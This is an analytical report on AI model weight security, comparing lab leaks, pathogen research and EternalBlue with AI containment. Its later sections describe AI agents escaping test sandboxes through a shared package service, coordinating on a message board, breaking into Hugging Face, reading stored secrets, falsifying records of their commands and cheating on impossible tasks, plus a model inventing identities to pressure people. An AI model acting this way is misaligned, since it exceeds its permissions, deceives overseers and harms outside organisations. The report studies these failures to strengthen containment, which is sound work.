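Anthropic has also exposed secrets by accident. In late March 2026, it left internal files, including drafts about an unreleased model, in a part of its website's publishing system that anyone could search. A few days later, it included the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public update.

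Neither accident exposed weights. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on remote servers, so its code doesn't include the model. But programmers copied the code within hours, and Anthropic could not get every copy back.

An employee is unlikely to add a terabyte of weights to a software update without noticing. Weights could more plausibly leak through an error like the one with the internal files, because a wrong privacy setting can let strangers download a file of any size without an employee having to move it. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping weights on systems that have no public setting.

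### What OpenAI's staff had been saying

After OpenAI disclosed the hidden recorder, Reuters interviewed people who knew about the company's security. It reported in November 2026 that employees had been raising concerns with top executives and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Five people described the complaints. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

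The employees worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Anyone who could open the monorepo could read about many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. Three of the sources said staff often modified internal tools, such as the closed environments for testing new models, without anyone checking whether the changes were secure.

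In 2023, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its work. He sent it to some board members after that year's hack. Another researcher, Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo doesn't hold critical details of its models, including the weights. The company has had a new head of information security since October 2024 and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

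Later events support the critics, although most of them are anonymous and people who complained to their managers may remember being right more often than they were. Hacktron got into the monorepo in July, and OpenAI then took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to work on security, an effort that a company with few weaknesses would hardly have needed. Mint quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that they "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them.

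The warnings were mostly about ideas and code, though, and OpenAI's reply about the weights is plausible. The people who described the monorepo to the Wall Street Journal also thought the weights were stored elsewhere. Separate storage is sensible, but it doesn't protect the weights from someone who controls the code, because the programs that train and run a model have to read its weights. If an intruder slipped a malicious change into one of those programs, OpenAI's own servers could run it with access to the weights.

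### From breaches to leaked weights

Infobae sees a pattern in the Hacktron attack, the recorder and the Cathedral attack. It argues that every AI developer is in effect two companies, one that builds models under tight security and one that pays salaries and chats on Slack like any other business. On this view, the intruders got into the second company but could not get into the first.

As far as anyone knows, none of these incidents involved an attempt to reach the model weights. Hacktron stopped voluntarily, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and the recorder was there to pick up conversations. The incidents therefore can't show whether the protection around the weights works. The assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic around SL3 are a better guide to that.

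An office break-in could still be the first stage of a theft. Slack messages may reveal who handles the weights and which servers hold them. A stolen login may open one more system, and a salary list might help a foreign agency choose whom to bribe. RAND expected a real theft to take several attacks in sequence, and Hacktron completed at least two, from the forum to employees' accounts and from those accounts to the code. Only OpenAI could say how many more it would have needed.

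A successful theft might also leave no public trace, because companies often don't notice intruders. When Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations by mistake during security tests in 2026, two of the three were unaware of it (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). A frontier developer should be more alert than an average organisation, but even Google, one of the best-defended companies in the world, took a year and a half to catch Ding.

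Even a company that discovers a theft may not announce it, so the cases that become public are a skewed sample. Hacktron and Cathedral had a strong reason to publish because they make their living from security. Prosecutors publish when they bring charges, and a company usually has to disclose a breach that involves customers' data. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would say nothing, and its victim might also prefer to keep quiet. Zvi observes that most of the important recent hacks did little damage because friendly researchers carried them out, and he thinks this luck won't last. Hostile hackers may also have been just as active but kept much quieter about it.

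The clean record proves little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that five leading developers each had the same chance of having their weights stolen in any year, and that the thefts were independent. The years 2023 to 2025 then give 15 company-years. The table shows the chance that the public would have heard of no theft in that time.

| Yearly chance of theft per company | If every theft becomes public | If half do | If one in ten does |
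|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5% | 46% | 68% | 93% |
| 10% | 21% | 46% | 86% |
| 20% | 4% | 21% | 74% |

If every theft became public, three years without a reported theft would be strong evidence against a yearly risk of 20%, because the chance of that happening would be only 4%. If only one theft in ten became public, the same silence would be quite normal. The LessWrong commenter hoped for "state-proof" security with a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years, or about 5 to 11% a year. The record is compatible with that risk, a much lower one, or a considerably higher one.

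The absence of reports is more informative about public leaks. If someone posts a frontier model's weights for anyone to download, the world finds out within days, as it did with LLaMA. So the first column is roughly the right one for these leaks, which have been rare. This is some comfort to people whose main fear is a terrorist group, which would find it much easier to download a model than to steal one, but little comfort to those who fear a state, or who expect a state to lose its stolen copy later.

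Past rates may also be a poor guide because frontier models have become much more valuable to thieves. In 2024 a spy agency might reasonably have focused on other targets, but by 2026 a stolen model could have helped the thief attack another company.

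## Evidence from dangerous pathogens and leaked hacking tools

AI companies have guarded valuable weights for only a few years, so their record is too short to establish how often leaks will happen. Biologists and intelligence agencies have guarded dangerous things for much longer. Three cases from their fields bear on whether some things are too dangerous to make because they will get out: flu viruses that researchers altered to spread more easily, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and hacking tools that the NSA lost.

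### A flu virus that spreads between ferrets

H5N1 bird flu killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. In 2011, two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus would cause a pandemic.

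Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. American laboratories had reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In simple models, the chance that one such infection would spread widely was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.12% chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year.

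In the last step, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the death toll. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38% of the world's population. They applied that range to a population of about 7 billion and assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs multiply to about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip, because their final estimate, an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, fits a figure nearer 20 million.

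They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Laboratories that do this work are often safer than ordinary level 3 laboratories, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included work at other biosafety levels, so the true accident rate at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that supporters should have compared the benefits with what the same money could achieve in safer flu research, not with doing nothing. The same test would be useful for AI. If a developer could build a model that does most of the same work without the dangerous ability, the benefit of the dangerous model is only what it adds beyond the safer one.

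### Two estimates 40 million times apart

Fouchier replied with a calculation for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He pointed out that none of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he started from an infection rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year and reduced it for each safety measure.

| Step | Adjustment | Chance of an infection per year |
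|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in the US records | Starting point | Under 14 in a million per person |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | Divide by 10 | Under 1.4 in a million per person |
| Vaccinated staff | Reduce by 65% | Under 5 in 10 million per person |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | Reduce by 80% | About 1 in 10 million per person |
| Ten people with access | Multiply by 10 | About 1 in a million for the laboratory |

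Fouchier then divided the 5 to 60% chance of further spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated staff would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by 2 because the virus spread less easily than pandemic flu. He estimated that an infection would spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. He called this risk "negligible" and noted that flu pandemics occur naturally about every 30 years.

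The upper ends of the two estimates of the risk of a pandemic starting differ by a factor of about 40 million. Almost all of the gap comes from how much each side thinks safety measures reduce the risk. Fouchier's reductions for cabinets, training, vaccines, drugs and quarantine account for a factor of about 1.4 million. Everything else, including his decision to leave out bacterial infections, accounts for a factor of less than 30. Fouchier (2015) seems to have recognized this, calling the adjustment for biosafety measures "the key challenge in this debate" in a reply to another critic.

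In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called Fouchier's factor of 10 arbitrary and said no data supported his factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. Many of the workers in the original accident records had also been vaccinated or treated, so Fouchier counted some of the protection twice.

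They also corrected his statistics. If nobody has observed an accident in *N* laboratory-years, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3/*N*, not 1/*N*. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years as the denominator, the upper end is about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they started with.

Their best point was that safety measures work only inside the laboratory that has them. In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had three accidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed the material was safe. People in the laboratories that received it had no special cabinets and no reason to take antiviral drugs.

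Multiplying safety factors assumes that each one still works when the others have failed, but one mistake can bypass them all. An AI developer could wrongly make the same assumption when it multiplies the benefits of encrypted chips, a cap on outgoing data and a rule that two people approve every transfer, and then lose the weights from a forgotten copy on an ordinary server. Still, Fouchier was right that an average across ordinary laboratories is weak evidence about the risk at an unusually careful one.

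Both sides had more than 2,000 laboratory-years of official records and still disagreed this much. AI companies have far fewer years of experience and no reliable count of thefts, so any precise estimate of the chance of a leak, high or low, deserves suspicion.

### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

In January 2012, Fouchier and other flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible, but the pause lasted a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the later American rules.

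A 2013 framework for the US health department allowed funding for work on an altered virus only if that virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a disease that could never arise naturally brings little benefit, because the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory.

After the CDC accidents, the government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The health department ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing projects case by case. It reviewed only four in seven years, approving two with changes, funding the safer parts of another and rejecting the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research of this kind. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed,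 and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

Some researchers objected that a rule can't cover experiments "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen, because nobody knows what an experiment will produce until it is over. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have begun. This is also a good reply to AI developers who say they can't know a model's abilities before training it, because they can act on a reasonable forecast without being certain.

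A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order the day before told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). They missed the deadline by most of a year, releasing the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July 2026.

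U.S. government policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers seven kinds of change, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, when the result could seriously harm society. Borderline projects need approval from an independent body. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that such projects must stay paused until the agency, a major funder of medical research, has written its own rules.

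In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson welcomed the US government's new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research and interpreted it as forbidding experiments like Fouchier's. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that other specialists fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

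The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and the government says that doing so would take further legislation. That gap would matter much more in AI. Many virologists depend on public grants, but frontier AI companies raise their own money, so a ban on federal funding would hardly affect them.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left hand and a right hand. Life on Earth normally uses just one form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the chemist Jack Szostak thinks it is "probably quite some ways off". *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years.

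In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

They argue that the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check have to fit the molecules they act on, as a glove fits a hand. The viruses that kill bacteria probably couldn't infect a mirror bacterium, some antibiotics might not work against it, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Even a mirror bacterium that could infect only a few kinds of host might cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm" (quoted in Labroots, 2024).

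Some of the authors had a lot to lose by saying this. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of them had received a $3 million grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the authors at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

Researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed a similar statement. In July 2026, about 19 months after the first warning, the US government's new policy counted creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, though only in a footnote. The agreement is still mostly voluntary. People behind the later statement warn in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined bad actor once the technology exists. The danger is a prediction, and the only direct test would be to make the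 organism.

Mirror bacteria are the best precedent for the view that people should never build certain things. The scientists who might have made them considered the danger and stopped. But they stopped at least a decade before they could have succeeded, when no company was selling mirror bacteria and no country was racing to make them. Even then, they left open the possibility of reconsidering if the evidence changes.

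### EternalBlue

The NSA found a flaw in the way Windows computers share files and wrote a program, EternalBlue, that used it to break in. According to The Next Web (2017), the agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for more than five years while its staff debated whether to disclose it. A former employee feared that if a target discovered the tool and turned it against the US, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable", according to a Washington Post report cited in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*

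An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in 2016. Russo writes that in January 2017 the group posted screenshots showing that it also had EternalBlue. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

On 12 May, somebody launched WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It searched for vulnerable computers, broke in with EternalBlue and installed a copy of itself, which then did the same. It infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and diverted ambulances, according to Bad.Technology's *WannaCry Ransomware Shuts Down NHS Hospitals and Hits 200,000 Systems*. A researcher stopped it by finding a kill switch, though Tripwire, a security company, noted that anyone could easily have relaunched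 WannaCry with the kill switch removed. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed on 27 June and caused billions of dollars in damage.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry appeared and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Many organisations had not installed it. Others ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Tripwire points out that Microsoft had written patches for these versions too but had not made them public. NotPetya could also use passwords from an infected computer to reach patched machines on the same network.

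Fortune (2017) reported that security experts gave the NSA credit for warning Microsoft before the leak. The warning protected everyone who updated in time. But if the agency had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable by 2017.

The case also suggests that a government that steals a dangerous model may fail to keep it from others. The NSA had strong reasons to guard EternalBlue, and more skill than almost anyone, but it still lost the tool.

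### How AI weights compare

| | Altered flu virus | Mirror bacterium | EternalBlue | AI weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it? | Yes, with a laboratory | Yes, because it would reproduce | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, but a large model needs many chips to run |
| Does it spread by itself? | Yes, if it infects people easily | Probably | Only as part of a program like WannaCry | No, unless an AI system copies itself |
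| Can defenders patch the harm? | Partly, with vaccines and drugs | Perhaps not | Yes, if people install the update | Often for software flaws, slowly for pathogens |
| Would a rival make it anyway? | Possibly, and nature might too | Not soon | Others could have found the flaw | Probably, within a year or so |

The comparison with pathogens is limited because viruses spread by themselves. A careless worker who catches one can unintentionally start a pandemic, whereas leaked model weights harm nobody until someone runs the model and misuses it. Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate a death toll from accidents alone, but a similar calculation for AI must also include the chance that somebody who gets the weights is both willing and able to cause a catastrophe with them.

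The pathogen comparison may understate the danger of a leaked model in one respect. An altered virus causes one disease, and scientists can start work on a vaccine for it. A model with deep knowledge of biology might help people make several pathogens, including ones its developer never thought of.

Viruses and models also differ a little in how they can be copied. Lipsitch and Inglesby worried that someone could recreate an altered virus from a published paper, without stealing anything. Nobody can recreate a model's exact weights from a paper, although a rival with enough money may be able to train an equally capable model. EternalBlue was easier to use than a virus or a model because it ran on ordinary computers.

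EternalBlue is the closest precedent for patching after a leak, but it relied on a flaw that one update could fix. A model that is good at hacking could find another flaw after each update. The NSA knew which tool it had lost and could tell Microsoft what to fix, whereas an AI developer would not know which flaws a stolen copy would find. The developer could use its own copy to look for flaws first, but WannaCry suggests that this would not be enough, because hundreds of thousands of computers were still exposed two months after Microsoft released the fix.

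Mirror bacteria are a poor guide to what happens when only some people hold back. If the few scientists able to work on them refuse, the bacteria will probably not exist for a long time, whereas an AI company that refuses may delay a dangerous model by only a few months. Applied to AI, Epstein's No Blue Sky principle would count most heavily against a company about to create an ability that nobody else is close to having, and much less against one catching up with its rivals.

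EternalBlue doesn't fit the argument against building very well either. The flaw was in Windows whether or not the NSA wrote a program to exploit it, and someone else might have found it. The NSA could also have told Microsoft about the flaw as soon as it found it, which would have been better than doing nothing. An AI developer that decides not to build a model doesn't make anyone's software safer. If it builds the model and uses it to find flaws, it can report them, but it then has to protect the model's weights.

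## The case for containment, and how it has held

Supporters of containment think a developer can get the benefits of a dangerous model without letting it leak. The developer would run the model only on isolated systems, give few people access, monitor what it does and keep the ability to shut it down.

The case for containment is strongest for a model that the public never uses. Its weights can stay at one or two sites, on machines with little connection to the outside. The developer can start with small tests and stop if the results are alarming. It can also learn what nobody could learn without the model, such as how dangerous it is and which flaws it can find in widely used software. Refusing to build the model gives up those benefits for certain, to avoid a leak that might never happen. Security may also improve along with the models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical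 capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

No single protection has to be perfect if an attacker must get past several. If four protections each stop 80% of attempts and fail independently, only 0.2^4, or 0.16%, of attempts succeed. But the dispute over flu viruses showed how misleading this multiplication can be. If one mistake disables all four 5% of the time, about 5.2% of attempts succeed, more than 30 times as many.

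### What each layer is for

Containment has to protect against outside thieves, insiders, and a model that exceeds its limits. Most protections work better against some of these threats than others.

| Layer | Against an outside thief | Against an insider | Against the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Little help | Little help | Keeps its programs away from other systems |
| Network limits | Make it harder to get in and to send weights out | Slow a theft over the network, but not one by hard drive | Keep it off the internet |
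| Few people with access | Leaves fewer accounts to hijack | Leaves fewer people who could leak | Little help |
| Monitoring | Can reveal an intrusion | Can reveal unusual copying | Can reveal forbidden actions |
| Power to stop | Can interrupt a theft | Can cut off the person's access | Can end the run |
| Training the model to respect limits | No help once the thief has the weights | Little help | Makes it less likely to try to get out |

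A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that carries out the actions a model chooses, such as running a program. The model's weights are normally on other machines, which do its calculations. A model can therefore break out of its sandbox without its weights being moved, and a thief can steal the weights without entering the sandbox. But an escaped model could cause a leak by reaching the weights or by giving outsiders a way in.

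Monitoring used to mean mostly watching network traffic and logins. AI companies now also use automated systems to read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task. This can reveal a plan to break the rules before the model acts on it.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

The most serious known failure of containment happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

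The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. But they all had access to one internal service that supplied software packages, and that service was connected to the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in the shared service |
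| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking tests, but they decide not to stop them |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the service; OpenAI finds that it has been compromised and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
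| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public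 could already use in a more restricted form.

Some of the agents looked for credentials, others looked for software flaws, and a few handed out assignments. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access to several parts. They also downloaded private code and data.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew the source, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. In its first public statement, OpenAI said its own security team had also discovered the activity. The later technical report makes this less reassuring, because the alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

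### Impossible tasks and missing monitors

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But after reading about ExploitGym online, they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each code. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check,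 so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Many agents noted in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI found that its training had probably encouraged this. The training had rewarded some agents for results they achieved by cheating or finding unauthorised ways to communicate.

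OpenAI was also running the tests without some of its best protections, including its systems that read chains of thought. The company says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, which weakens the evidence.

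OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further, claiming that the safeguards the company already used for its customers would have prevented the incident. In one experiment, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses cut its tendency to attack surrounding systems more than 100-fold. The claim is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own tests. The company's agreement with the outside researchers excluded the question of how well its safeguards work.

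The agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had run one command but made it look as though it had run another. These were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders see, which is hard to reconcile with the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers. Neither account describes agents hiding their chains of thought, so a monitor could still have read their plans, but a company can't rely on monitoring if the model can rewrite the records being monitored.

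### No weights reported missing

Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers reported that any model's weights left the company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or how its products work, but it is not as explicit about weights. The outside researchers could not settle the question because their agreement also did not cover the extent of the security breach.

The agents got far enough to make the question reasonable. They read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud service where OpenAI stored them. These included credentials belonging to OpenAI's intrusion-detection tool, so a break-in through one layer of security could have weakened another. The agents also changed network settings in a way that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet, which a human thief could have tried to exploit.

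The delay also matters for the argument about leaks. Agents had a route from the sandboxes to the internet for about 50 days between 26 May and 20 July, excluding the short period after OpenAI repaired the service. Under the cap of 10 gigabytes a day described earlier, that is long enough to steal a 2-terabyte model compressed to 500 gigabytes.

The agents were not trying to take model weights, and weights should have better protection than a test sandbox. Still, OpenAI needed almost two months to understand what its own agents were doing, even though they had crashed one of its services.

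### When somebody leaves the connection open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its past tests, where it found the three break-ins by Claude models mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these happened because an outside testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to escape containment.

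The test instructions falsely stated that the models had no internet access, so the models may have treated real computers as part of a simulation. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it can't. It also admits that the models were reckless, since they were willing to take harmful actions just to complete a test.

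Meta had a similar accident. A model it was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to a news report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) published on its website. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to tests by Irregular, a security company three of whose employees co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Developers that hire the same contractor can therefore be exposed to the same weaknesses, as can developers that share a software supplier.

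In its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions. According to the report on Lieu's website, the model invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

| Incident | Did the testers intend to allow internet access? | What it tests |
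|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, and the agents broke through the barrier | Whether isolation, monitoring and staff can contain a capable model |
| Anthropic | No, but someone left the connection open | Whether people set up and check the isolation correctly |
| Meta | No, but a contractor misconfigured the environment | The same |
| AI Security Institute | Yes | Whether the model respects limits when it has internet access |

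Only the OpenAI case shows how a working sandbox held up against models trying to get out. The Anthropic and Meta cases are evidence about human error, which matters just as much in practice because a strong sandbox is useless if somebody leaves it open. The British case provides little evidence about isolation, but it suggests that developers can't rely on a model's training alone. None of the four tested whether a company could stop a thief from stealing its weights.

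### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and cut the sandboxes off from outside networks on 19 and 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models involved, and it had locked down their weights. The company could stop the models, but it didn't have a complete list of what to stop, and on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

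OpenAI then moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. This is a sensible precaution for any dangerous model, and OpenAI could have taken it before the incident.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned such run until 28 August, and was still delaying some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

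OpenAI used the time to rebuild its research environments. It removed the shared software service from the sandboxes and put two separate layers of network controls around the riskiest work. It also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, a newer model with stronger hacking skills, the requirement covers all tool use.

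The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert is severe, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Faster agents might not leave that much time, and OpenAI says it wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems.

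The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a large overhead, but well below the 50% slowdown in research that Brundage thought no competitive company would accept. The comparison is imperfect because one figure measures computing power and the other measures research speed, and OpenAI also had to move engineers from other work and delay research. Even so, the estimate suggests that this layer of monitoring is practical for a company.

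OpenAI also changed how it trains its models to behave. It built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already understood, so a model that passes may still misbehave in a situation nobody has thought to test.

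In mid-August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, the company disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own.

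Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of containment, the correct configuration of the test environment. It has since added a system that blocks a model's escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to check that the sandbox is closed before each test and that the task can be solved. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed the hacking tests and most of the training, but some high-risk training environments were still awaiting review.

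As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, and none of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. This is some evidence for OpenAI's explanation that flawed training contributed to the July incident. Both companies can reduce the problem by fixing flawed training tasks, but Anthropic concedes that some still get past its checks.

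These pauses were real but narrow. Axios pointed out that neither company stopped developing more capable models. The pauses made existing weights safer only because the companies used the time to improve security.

Some of the work most relevant to theft came earlier, in a company-wide security effort that Anthropic began in April because it thought Mythos had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. But the company concedes that it overlooked the tests in this effort, especially those that outsiders ran.

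### A model that stays inside the company

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic has a model it doesn't plan to release. The company calls it Model 2 in a risk report and describes a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

Because Model 2 is unreleased, customers can't misuse it and there are fewer copies to steal. But Anthropic uses it heavily to write code, run AI agents and generate data. That makes it part of the company's daily operations, unlike a model that a few researchers run in a sealed room. The draft SL5 standard would allow heavy internal use, but only under the strict isolation described earlier.

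The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also unreleased, and only a few OpenAI staff used it. In one way that made it more dangerous, because OpenAI had put its strongest safeguards around the products it sold. A developer that considers an unreleased model safe may protect it less carefully than a released one.

Without the other layers, building a model but not releasing it therefore only reduces exposure. Anthropic has some of these layers, including monitoring of its internal agents and restrictions on access to weights. But, as described earlier, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against the most capable states. Its decision not to sell Model 2 would do little to stop one of those states from obtaining it.

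It is also hard to know how much protection Model 2 needs. Anthropic says it is less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models' abilities. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents.

### Did containment fail?

One view is that containment failed its first hard test. OpenAI had tested its sandbox in advance, but the agents broke out. After OpenAI closed the route they had used, they were back on the internet about two days later. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but let the tests continue or restart. An outside company had to stop the attack.

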